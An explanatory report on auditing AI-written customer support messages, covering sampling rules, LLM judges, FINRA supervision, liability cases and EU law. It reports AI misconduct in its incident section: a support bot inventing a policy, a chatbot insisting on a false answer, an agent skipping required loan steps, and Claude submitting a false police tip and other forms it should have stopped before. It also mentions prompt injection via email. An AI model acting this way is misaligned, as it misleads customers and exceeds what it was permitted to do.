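Quality engineers know that inspectors can miss defects. *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk*, by Barnes, Hood and Giannini, extends Dodge's formulas to inspections that can miss contamination. The industrial standard *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* includes instructions for when a second inspector finds a defect that the first had passed. A support team could likewise have a second person reread some of the drafts that reviewers approve during full review. If that person finds an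 error, the team should extend full review.

### Rules for demotion and return

A company should write its demotion rules before it promotes a class, because a manager who has already reassigned the reviewers has a reason to explain away a bad result. The rules can depend on how much harm an error does. For large refunds, one confirmed material error in the sample could bring back full review at once. For parcel dates, the company could use CSP-3, which brings back full review only after a second error, whether in the next few messages or in a later sample. A CUSUM alarm should demote either class.

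When the company knows about a change that could make drafts wrong, it can restore full review without waiting for the audit. For example, if it shortens its return period, it can put refund and return messages back under full review that morning, before any bad reply goes out.

A clean run alone isn't enough to return a class of messages from full review to auditing, because any class will eventually produce one by luck. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, therefore requires both a clean run and a fix for the cause of the defects before inspection returns from tightened to normal.

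Hryniewicz describes another safeguard, proposed by Belyaev in 1975, in which each error lengthens the remaining run. With i = 100, an error in the 40th draft adds 100 to the 60 still to pass, so the next 160 drafts must all be correct. A class with an error rate of 0.5% leaves full review after about 200 drafts on average. A class with a rate of 1% or more may pass by luck a few times, but in the long run it stays under full review. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, the 1% cut-off rises to 3%.

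### Reserve review capacity

All these rules depend on someone being available to resume reviewing drafts. Suppose the invented company has reduced its 21 reviewers to three, who have 24 working hours a day in total. The audit takes more than three of those hours. In the remaining time, they could read about 1,240 drafts at one minute each, enough to cover all refund replies and about 940 other messages.

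That would cover a fault in one small class but not a fault in every class, such as one caused by a bad model update. If all 10,000 messages returned to full review, about 8,760 drafts would go unread on the first day and as many again on the next. Reviewers who rushed would catch a smaller share of errors just when errors were most common. The company should therefore plan its reserve for faults that affect several classes at once, not only for a fault in its largest class.

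The reserve may also be needed for many days. At an error rate of 5%, the 11 days of full review that Dodge's plan requires for refunds would take about 56 hours of reading. The industrial standard on continuous sampling calls for action when full inspection goes on too long. For a support desk, that could mean repairing the prompt or withdrawing the AI system from that class of messages.

Some measures reduce the number of people needed. Keeping the previous model and prompt ready lets engineers undo a bad update within minutes, though this can't repair an outdated policy page. The company can also rank its classes by how serious an error would be, so that scarce reviewers start with refunds while customers with delivery queries wait or get a short message about the delay. Employees who now do other work could help, if they still know the policies and have access to the review screen. The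 company can test this by returning one class to full review for a day without warning and measuring how long the drafts wait.

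## Which messages should people look at after sending?

If 2% of messages are wrong, auditors who read a random sample find about one wrong message in every 50. Exception-based auditing is meant to find more errors in the same time by giving auditors the messages most likely to be wrong. An auditor reads each flagged message alongside the customer's question and the account records.

### What each flag misses

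The simplest flag is a list of risky words and phrases, such as "guarantee", "compensation" or "we will refund". Software can search every sent message for them at almost no cost. But the list can miss a promise that a language model words differently, such as "you'll have the money back by Friday". It also can't distinguish a correct $40 refund from an incorrect $65 one, because both messages contain the same words. It would flag nearly all of the invented company's 300 daily refund replies.

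As with templates, comparing a message with the account records can reveal a wrong amount but not an unanswered question. It also can't reveal a wrong explanation of a policy, because the explanation doesn't correspond to a field in a record. The company can run most of these checks before sending, but some become possible only later. If a reply tells Maya that her refund will arrive within five working days, software can check on the sixth whether the payment went through.

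A company can also compare the software's log of its own steps with the company's written procedures. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents follow such procedures. In one example, a loan requires a risk assessment before approval. If an AI agent skips the assessment and approves the loan, the customer gets what they wanted and has no reason to complain. The benchmark gives a conversation no credit if steps are missing, added or out of order, and a company could flag live conversations in the same way. Some of the AI agents tested carried on without information they needed or after a lookup had failed, though the models were old and newer ones may do this less often. A log check can't find a wrong sentence in a message if the agent followed all the right steps.

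Customers give signals too, when they write again, complain or become angry. At Alibaba, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue, so a flag for repeat contact would have selected nearly half of all conversations. Complaints are more specific, but customers can complain only once they discover the mistake. If refund replies still promise a 30-day return period when the policy allows 14 days, a customer may learn this on day 20, when the company refuses her return. By then, 6,000 replies could have gone out with the same error. Software can also look for anger, as Alibaba's did to hand over live chats, but anger is an unreliable sign of error because a customer may be furious about a correct refusal or polite about a wrong one.

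None of these customer signals appears when someone believes a wrong answer. Suppose the company repays return postage on faulty goods and Maya's kettle was faulty, but the reply says it never repays postage. She says thank you, closes the chat and loses $6. She might even give the conversation a good rating. If the reply had promised her too much, she would have written again when the money didn't arrive. Customer signals reveal overly generous promises more often than overly strict refusals. A company that fixes only the mistakes customers report will tend to keep making those that leave customers worse off without their knowing.

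### Why flags can't give the error rate

Suppose the invented company sends all 10,000 daily messages without review and 200 of them are wrong. It flags 500 messages, including 80 of the wrong ones.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,380 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Auditors who read only flagged messages (the first row) find that 16% of them are wrong, eight times the true rate of 2% for all messages. Dividing the 80 errors they find by all 10,000 messages gives 0.8%, which is too low. They can't work out the true rate from flagged messages alone, because they would find the same 80 errors whether the flags had missed 20 others or 1,000.

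Trends in flagged errors can mislead in the same way. If the count falls from 80 a day to 40, the drafts may have improved, or the AI system may be making a different kind of error that the flags miss.

Auditors can fill in the second row by reading a random sample of the unflagged messages. If they read 2%, or 190 a day, they should find about 24 errors in ten days. Each sampled message represents 50, so 24 errors give an estimate of 1,200 in ten days, or 120 a day, with a 95% interval of about 77 to 179 a day. The flags therefore catch somewhere between 31% and 51% of all errors.

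This assumes that auditors notice every error in the messages they read. If they notice only a third of the errors in both flagged and unflagged messages, they will still correctly estimate the share of errors that the flags catch, but they will put the total at 67 errors a day instead of 200. If they read flagged messages more carefully because they expect a problem, the flags will seem better than they are. As with confidence scores, the screen should hide the flag until the auditor has recorded a verdict.

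The random sample is the only systematic evidence of what the flags miss, but auditors find errors in it slowly. At one minute per message, they find an error about every six minutes among flagged messages and every 80 minutes in the random sample. A manager who is short of staff may therefore be tempted to cut the sample.

### Word lists and sampling at US securities firms

US securities brokers have combined flags and samples for many years. The predecessors of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, once required brokers to review all correspondence about soliciting or carrying out trades. They relaxed this rule in 1998 because growing use of email had made it hard to follow, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007). The rules were written for human authors, and the notice doesn't measure how many bad messages each method catches,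 so it is better evidence of how to organise an audit than of how well the audit works.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) explains that, under Rule 2210, a written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a "retail communication". A registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must normally approve it before use. The exceptions include messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. A message to 25 or fewer retail customers is correspondence, which firms can supervise more flexibly. A broker's template that promotes a fund to thousands of customers would therefore need prior approval, while a single reply about the same fund might not. Both messages must be fair, balanced and free of misleading claims.

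FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires firms to have written procedures for reviewing correspondence, which must identify complaints, customers' instructions and messages on subjects that need review. A firm that doesn't review all correspondence before sending must train its staff in the procedures, document the training and check that they follow them. The record of each review must show who read which message, when, and what the firm did about any significant problem. Merely opening a message doesn't count as review. A principal can delegate the reading but remains responsible for it. With narrow exceptions, supervisors can't review their own work or have their pay set by the people they supervise. A support desk could apply the same rule to its auditors.

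The 2007 notice describes two ways to choose which messages to read: word lists and random samples. It advises firms to keep the list confidential, update it and exclude standard disclaimers, since "firm does not guarantee" would otherwise flag every email that contains it. Firms needn't read every flagged message, but the notice says they should record why they left any unread. It sets no minimum percentage for random samples and suggests reading more messages from employees with a disciplinary record. It recommends considering both methods together because each has weaknesses. Word lists could not catch words in encrypted files or images, and a broker could avoid the listed words on purpose. An AI system can also avoid them by accident because its wording varies.

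The same duties apply to AI-written messages. FINRA stated in answers published in May 2024 that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. A chatbot's messages can fall under either rule, depending on their content and how many people receive them. If a firm also uses AI to review correspondence, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) says its procedures should address the model's reliability and accuracy, including when a vendor supplies the tool.

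Later guidance is more specific about records. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists logs of prompts and outputs, a record of which model version the firm used and when, and regular human checks for errors or bias. DLA Piper (2025) reads the same guidance as expecting at least some human oversight or adapted quality testing. A support team needs these records too, because an auditor who finds a fault can't tell which other messages may contain it without knowing the model version.

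In July 2026, FINRA proposed letting firms decide which retail communications need prior approval, partly because AI can produce so many so quickly. Firms would weigh factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message recommends an investment, and past problems. The content standards would stay the same. Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* notes that the change would still need a separate filing and approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC approved an amendment to Rule 2210 in October 2026, but it concerns forecasts of investment performance, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*.

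The proposal doesn't settle how much sampling is enough. In a comment on it, Collins asks whether a firm with large volumes of AI-generated content could rely on a documented sampling method, and how the regulator would judge whether that method was reasonable.

The notice also shows that many faults survived prior approval by a qualified person. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it for the regulator's staff to check. Of 172,898 retail communications filed after first use from 2023 to 2025, FINRA found 10% noncompliant. Among 4,501 filed before first use, the share was 24%, largely because of new firms. Filings from firms in their first year had faults in 889 of 1,295 cases, compared with roughly 6% of the other filings made before first use. These faults include technical ones, and most of the filings promote investment funds, so the percentages don't apply to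 support replies. They also don't show what share of faults principals catch, because nobody counted the faults that principals had already corrected.

### LLM judges as a flag

An LLM judge can check every sent message for faults that a word list can't describe, such as an unanswered question. But even a fairly accurate judge produces many false alarms when most messages are correct. Suppose it gives the right verdict on 82% of wrong messages and 82% of correct ones. Of the company's 10,000 daily messages, it would flag 164 of the 200 wrong ones and 1,764 correct ones. Only 8.5% of the flagged messages would be wrong. That is about four times the share in a random sample, but reading them all would take 32 hours.

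The judge's verdicts also give a poor estimate of the error rate. In this example, it flags 19.28% of messages. If the company knows both accuracy figures exactly, it can calculate the true rate as (0.1928 − 0.18)/(0.82 − 0.18) = 2%. But if the judge actually flags 19% of correct messages instead of 18%, the same result implies an error rate of 0.4%, and if it flags 17%, the implied rate is 3.5%.

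Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 23,000 labelled correct messages, and the estimated error rate could still be off by 0.8 points. Careful readers could estimate the error rate about as precisely by reading 1,000 randomly chosen messages.

### How Nubank tested its judges

At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues built LLM judges for a customer support AI agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Three operations analysts labelled each conversation as pass or fail and explained why, and the majority verdict became the standard.

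The judge was a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, with brief instructions. A tuning program then ran for about 500 iterations. It gave GPT-5.1, a stronger model, the judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations, and GPT-5.1 proposed better instructions. The table shows how often the judge matched the analysts' majority verdict on conversations not used for tuning.

| What the judge checked | Labelled conversations | Always giving the more common verdict | First instructions | Tuned instructions |
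|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Collection of address details | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Check of delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The address judge is an example of what tuning can fix. At first it marked the AI agent as failing in conversations where nobody needed a new card or where the customer had only confirmed the address on file. The tuned instructions covered both cases and grew from about 12 lines to 80.

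This judge's 88.9% accuracy is uncertain because the researchers tested it on only 27 conversations, 30% of the 90 they had. The judge gave 24 correct verdicts, compared with 21 for always giving the more common verdict, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 71% to 98%. The margin of zero printed in the paper reflects only how little the result changed when they repeated the run on the same conversations. They also labelled 90 conversations for a judge of whether the AI agent had fully resolved the problem, which would have been the most relevant to omissions, but their accuracy table leaves that judge out.

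Agreement percentages can flatter a judge when most messages are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of messages on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two auditors each mark 20 of 1,000 messages as wrong, but only five messages are marked by both. They agree on 97% of messages, but they would agree on about 96% by chance, so kappa is 0.23.

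Gupta and colleagues say a kappa above 0.8 indicates clear, consistent labels. They require a minimum level of human agreement before they trust a judge, but don't specify it. Their published kappas compare models with one another. They gave seven models the same instructions for the card-reissue test. Before tuning, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini was zero, because the smaller model gave every conversation the same verdict. Tuning raised it to 0.745, and the closest pair, GPT-5 and o3, reached 0.95.

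High agreement between models suggests that the instructions are clear, but the models could still give the same wrong verdicts. All seven models came from OpenAI, so these results don't support the paper's claim that scores are stable across vendors.

### From judge scores to live results

Nubank used the judges to screen new versions of the card-delivery agent before testing them on customers, starting with 1% of traffic. It measured satisfaction with a transactional Net Promoter Score, for which customers rate how likely they are to recommend the service right after they contact support. Versions that failed fewer of the judges' tests generally scored higher with customers. The two best versions cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and had the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. Satisfaction rose very little for a version that had barely improved in the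 judges' tests.

Gupta and colleagues call this correlation strong but give no coefficient, and they had only ten new versions to compare with the original. Later versions also gained abilities, such as reissuing a card without human help, that could have improved both measures. The correlation is useful for deciding which version to try next, but it can't show that the judges catch wrong answers that customers believe, because those customers may still be satisfied.

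The same approach led to live tests of five AI agents. The table shows percentage-point changes from earlier or control versions. The last column compares satisfaction with the AI agent to satisfaction with expert staff.

| AI agent | Satisfaction | Issues resolved without staff | Gap to expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37.0 | +29.0 | −10.0 |
| Debt management | +40.0 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
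| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the one decline to temporary failures of the model service. The gap between the AI agent and expert staff was widest in debt management, where the agent has to compare instalment plans and deal with customers who are behind on loans.

The gap may be larger when the AI and the experts handle comparable cases. Nubank's AI agents hand conversations to staff when they lack data or confidence, and the researchers acknowledge that handing off difficult cases or frustrated customers can raise the AI's score. The experts therefore probably handled harder conversations.

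### Judging facts and judging tone

AI judges are less reliable on tone than on facts. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at the British bank NatWest that questions customers about suspicious payments and sorts their cases into fraud, scams and disputes. Experts tried the agent and gave yes-or-no ratings on ten criteria. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate conversations and compared its ratings with the experts'.

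They agreed 79% to 92% of the time on compliance, factual accuracy, relevance and the closing summary according to the results section, or 76% to 92% according to the conclusion. They agreed only about 60% of the time on subjective criteria such as empathy and frustration.

Atreya and colleagues don't report kappa, which could be much lower than the raw agreement. If people and the judge each approved 80% of conversations, they would agree on 68% by chance. Agreement of 76% would then give a kappa of 0.25, and 92% would give 0.75. For empathy, agreement of 60% would give a kappa of just 0.2, even if ratings were evenly split and chance agreement was only 50%. A company should therefore be cautious about using a judge to find cold replies or frustrated customers. Experts may also disagree with one another about empathy, which would limit how well any judge could match them.

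### When the writer and the judge make the same mistake

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose 80 of the company's 200 wrong messages repeat an outdated help page. If the judge checks replies against the same page, it will pass all 80. Even if it catches 82% of the other 120, it will catch only 49% of all the wrong messages.

Models can also share errors without sharing a source. Nubank's figures allow a rough check of this on the card-reissue test. The tuned GPT-4.1-mini judge disagreed with the analysts on 18% of conversations. Its kappa of 0.745 with GPT-4.1 corresponds to about 87% agreement if verdicts are evenly split, so the two models disagreed on about 13%. Even if GPT-4.1 was right every time they disagreed, both were wrong on at least 5%. If their errors had been unrelated, the two models would be expected to agree on at most 82%, however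 accurate GPT-4.1 was.

This calculation assumes that the accuracy and kappa figures describe similar conversations. Some of the shared errors may also be the analysts' labeling mistakes, or cases where the instructions led both models to the same wrong verdict. Labeling mistakes can't explain Litvak's 2026 result, in which the AI reviewers all missed the same seven planted omissions.

Using the same model to write and judge messages adds another risk, because models can recognise and favour their own text, according to research cited by Gupta and colleagues. They suggest using several models or prompts to reduce individual biases. But extra judges, like extra human readers, help only if they catch errors the others miss. Two judges that each miss 18% of errors would together miss about 3% if their misses were unrelated, but 18% if they always missed the same ones.

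Giving the judge different evidence may help more than adding another judge. For a refund reply, the company can supply the payment record, the current policy and a list of everything the customer asked, instead of only the page the writer used. The company can then test the judge on mistakes that people found in the random sample, especially in messages the judge passed. Testing only on messages the judge flagged would make the judge look better than it is.

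## What has gone wrong with unreviewed messages, and who answered for it?

Companies rarely publish the bad messages their audits find. Most known cases became public because a customer went to a tribunal, a web forum or a journalist, so they can't show how often unreviewed messages go wrong. They are more useful for working out which check was missing, how long the fault lasted and who was held responsible.

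### Air Canada's refund advice

The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare even after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction six days later.

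Air Canada refused. In February 2023, 89 days after the chatbot's reply, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Anyone could have found the contradiction by comparing the chatbot's answer with the linked page, but the airline acknowledged it only after Moffatt had written for months and sent a screenshot.

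The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest covering interest and fees. The damages calculation contains two C$10 errors. The two fares add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare should have been C$464.23, not C$474.23. Moffatt therefore received C$20 too little. Code can catch this kind of mistake by adding up the parts of an amount.

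Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so somebody may have written the answer in advance. If so, everyone who asked the same question would have received the same faulty template.

### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. According to eWeek, one user asked customer support why and received an email from "Sam", who said that limiting each subscription to one device was "a core security feature". Sam was an AI system, and Cursor had no such rule.

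The user posted the answer on Reddit, where other programmers took it as confirmation of a new policy. Several said they were cancelling their subscriptions. According to dev.ua, a Cursor employee corrected the answer there three hours later, and one of the founders apologised. Cursor responded that quickly because the customer had made the message public. A random audit of 2% of emails would have caught, on average, one in 50 such replies.

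It isn't clear how many customers received the invented rule. Fortune describes several, while eWeek describes one. The number matters for the repair because a search for the original sentence could miss copies that the model worded differently. If the rule had come from a help page, correcting the page would have stopped the error, but an invented rule has no source to correct. Cursor could have held back any reply that stated a policy without citing a current policy page. That check would also delay some correct answers, but a false rule about who may use the product can do far more harm than a delay.

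### A car dealer's offer

Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) describes a case from that year in which "Quinn", a chatbot at BMW Toronto, offered by text message to buy back a customer's 2021 BMW X3 for C$27,162.79 and booked an appointment to complete the sale. An employee later noticed that the amount was wrong and phoned to withdraw the offer. The dealer explained that the chatbot had confused the amount the customer still owed on his loan with the price the dealer would pay for the car.

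Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes a customer who was delighted with a chatbot's buy-back offer because it covered his loan. The dealer revoked the offer, then restored it after the broadcaster CBC got in touch. No court decided whether the offer was binding, so the case is evidence only of what bad publicity can achieve.

The figure was genuine but came from the wrong field. A check that only confirmed the amount was in the customer's file would have passed it, just as a check against the order total would pass Maya's $65 refund. A rule that an employee must approve every purchase offer would have stopped it. Review after sending found the mistake, but by then correcting it meant taking something away from the customer. A company can usually correct an offer that was too low by paying the difference, but when the offer was too high,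 it must either honour it or break a promise.

Even an accurate reply can be unsuitable. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* reports that an assistant at Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, gave step-by-step instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord. In Queensland, it is illegal to do this work without a licence. A check against an electrical manual could have passed every step. Bunnings later tightened its safeguards, but it needed a rule from the start that sent questions about electrical work to an employee.

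### A false tip to the police

The clearest recent example of slow detection comes from outside customer service. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. It submitted the site's form with text claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description.

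CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and then stopped the automated process that had produced it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip, although it was in their records. They called the delay "unacceptable".

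According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A list of forbidden actions covers only the actions its writers thought of. Anthropic could instead have listed the few sites where the model could submit anything, or had the software stop before every submission. Logging each submission as an exception would not have prevented the tip, but someone who read the log daily could have found it the next morning.

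Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right for the tip, because the police site marked it as spam and no investigator received it. But the filter belonged to the recipient, and officials did not explain why it caught the message. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) also reports a separate case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

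Anthropic has not published how many forms the process submitted, so we can't work out how many bad messages it sent in the 72 days. Unlike a support desk's customer, the recipient had never contacted the sender. A customer who gets an odd reply can at least write back to the company. Outsiders can also manipulate AI agents that can send email, for instance by hiding instructions in a message the agent reads.

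### One mistake, many copies

Employees make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same one on the same day. Suppose 20 employees write the invented company's 300 daily refund replies, 15 each, and one employee still quotes the old 30-day return period. Fifteen customers a day get the wrong answer, and the other 285 get the right one. A customer who asks again will probably reach someone else and notice the contradiction.

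If an AI system takes the old period from a help page, all 300 replies give the same wrong answer. A careful customer who asks twice gets it both times and has more reason to believe it.

An average error rate doesn't show this difference. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the company sends about three wrong refund replies a day and seldom more than seven. If a shared fault instead makes every reply wrong on one day in 100, the average is still three a day, but all 300 errors fall on one day and the other 99 days have none. In the second case, a company that checked every refund reply for four days would have a 96% chance of seeing no errors. From those roughly 1,200 clean replies, the usual formula, which assumes independent errors, would wrongly put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.25%.

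Staff can fix a fault that affects many replies at its source, but the replies already sent can be costly. Suppose the fault lasts ten days and reaches 3,000 customers, one in ten of whom relies on the reply and loses as much as Moffatt did. Damages would total about C$195,000. One such claim cost Air Canada C$812.02, and the decision does not show whether the airline looked for other travellers who had received the same advice.

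### How often companies pull back

In the largest survey on the subject, Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), 74% of the companies that had put an AI agent into live customer communication had at some point rolled one back or shut one down because of what Sinch calls a governance failure. The figure was 81% among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature.

Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes a large sample of 2,527 managers in ten countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An independent panel recruited them, and they answered in January 2026. However, Sinch commissioned the survey and sells messaging services. In ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*, Sinch's product chief argues that communications infrastructure should provide many of the safety systems that companies now build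 themselves, and alarming figures help to sell such infrastructure.

The question also covered any rollback or shutdown of a deployed agent, so an agent that a company paused for an afternoon counts the same as one it abandoned. Some of these rollbacks may have been good decisions. For example, a company that returns refund replies to full review after an audit alarm is following its demotion rule, but it would still answer yes.

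Sinch attributes the 81% to better monitoring, arguing that companies with mature safeguards notice faults that others miss. This is plausible, but the survey can't rule out two other explanations. Companies with mature safeguards may run more agents, which gives them more chances of a failure. Even with identical monitoring, if each agent had a 25% chance of a rollback, a company with five agents would have a 76% chance of at least one, and a company with six would have an 82% chance. Alternatively, some companies may have built strong safeguards only after a rollback. To test the monitoring explanation, a survey would need to record the number of rollbacks per agent and how long each fault lasted before anyone noticed it.

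Exposure of customers' personal data led to rollbacks at 31% of the companies (about 42% of those that had a rollback), invented answers or damage to the brand at 22% (about 30%), and the inability to trace what had happened at 16% (about 22%). A confidence score doesn't protect against a correct answer that contains another customer's address. Companies need a separate check for personal data before sending, because a later correction can't undo the disclosure.

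### Liability for what the system writes

Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, because customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another.

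The decision leaves two possible defences open. First, a company could argue that it took reasonable care. Air Canada didn't explain how it kept its chatbot accurate, but another company could present records of error tests, random audits and quick corrections. Whether a tribunal would accept a 2% audit as reasonable care is untested. Second, a company could rely on its contract. Air Canada tried this but didn't supply the relevant terms, so Rivers never had to decide whether they protected the airline.

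Other countries don't have to follow a Canadian small-claims tribunal. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha note that no reported South African case had tested the question, but say courts there could well adopt similar reasoning. Inside Retail reports that Australia's consumer regulator has warned companies they may face penalties for misleading AI-generated answers. A chatbot's answer could break the law by wrongly denying a customer's right to a refund, as well as by promising too much.

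A Chinese court reached a different result in a case with different facts. According to SUD.UA's *ШІ пообіцяв користувачу $14000, якщо його інформація буде фейком*, a Ukrainian report, a man named Liang asked a general AI chatbot about a university. The chatbot gave the wrong location for the main campus, insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding declaration of intent and that the developer had met its duties, partly by warning that answers might be inaccurate.

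The two decisions are compatible. The chatbot in Liang's case answered a question about a university that its operator didn't run, while Air Canada's described the airline's own refund rules to a customer who was about to pay the airline. A company that answers questions about its own orders and policies is much closer to Air Canada, and a general warning about AI mistakes gives it little reason to assume it would escape liability.

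Arguing that the software had no authority to make promises may not help either. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal analysis from October 2026, explains that a statement may fail to change a contract and still mislead the customer. Much depends on how reasonable it was to rely on the answer. Maya has more reason to rely on a reply inside her account that uses her name and order number than on opening hours given by a chatbot on a public page.

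The same analysis identifies a risk in the messages a company receives. A customer may tell the chatbot that she is disputing a charge or cancelling a contract, which can start a legal deadline. If the software replies politely but never passes the notice on, an auditor who looks only for false sentences will miss the failure. Software should search incoming messages for such notices and send them to an employee, whatever stage the message class has reached. After an error, the company may also be legally required to find out who else was affected, which is a reason to keep version records.

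None of these arguments depends on whether an employee approved the message. The company is answerable to the customer even when employees review every message, much as US securities firms are responsible for their communications no matter who or what writes them. Withdrawing review changes how many errors the company must answer for and what evidence it can produce that it took care.

### When customers must learn that they are dealing with AI

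Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. It isn't needed where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. Regulators can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

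It is far from obvious that an AI wrote an email signed "Sam". If Cursor's system sent the same message to a customer in the EU today without disclosing that, it would be hard to defend.

The provider must design the system so that people are informed. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A retailer that builds its own support agent on a purchased language model may therefore be the provider. A retailer that buys a finished product will usually depend on the vendor to build in the notice, and should check that its own settings don't hide it.

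Moving from full review to automatic sending can trigger this duty. The customer is arguably interacting with an employee while that employee reads, approves and sends each draft, but is interacting with the software once it sends replies itself. If only some drafts score above the threshold, a conversation may contain both kinds of message. The simplest safe course is to put a notice at the start of every conversation before moving the class to automatic sending.

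Article 50 has another rule for AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. That exemption doesn't apply to direct conversations with an AI system, and a private reply about a refund normally falls outside the rule anyway.

A notice does little about the other problems. It doesn't correct a wrong refund deadline, and Article 50 sets no accuracy standard for the reply. It is also unlikely to reduce satisfaction much, since the AI label had only a small effect in the Duke University patient survey.

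### When a message carries a significant decision

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

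Most support messages don't reach this level. An answer about a parcel doesn't decide anything, and refusing to repay Maya's $6 postage would hardly be significant. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank's message rejecting a repayment plan could also qualify, depending on its consequences for the customer.

The rule concerns the decision, not the wording of the message. If an employee examines an application, refuses it and asks the AI system to write the letter, a person has made the decision, even if nobody reads the letter before it goes out. If the software decides and an employee only corrects the letter's tone, the employee has reviewed the message but not the decision. A company can therefore review every draft and still make decisions based solely on automated processing.

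Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider the relevant data and do more than make a token gesture. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case of 7 December 2023, holding that a credit agency's automatic score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. A similar question could arise when a support agent almost always follows the software's recommendation, although the case concerned credit scores and did not settle how much checking a human reviewer must do.

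That makes the weak review found in the hospital tests a legal problem as well as a practical one. A reviewer who has one minute per draft and sees the text of a refusal, but not the account behind it, has little basis for changing the outcome. A random audit afterwards is even weaker protection, since auditing 2% of decisions leaves the other 98% without human involvement.

The company can collect evidence about this before a regulator asks by planting some clearly wrong refusals and recording how many the reviewers reverse.
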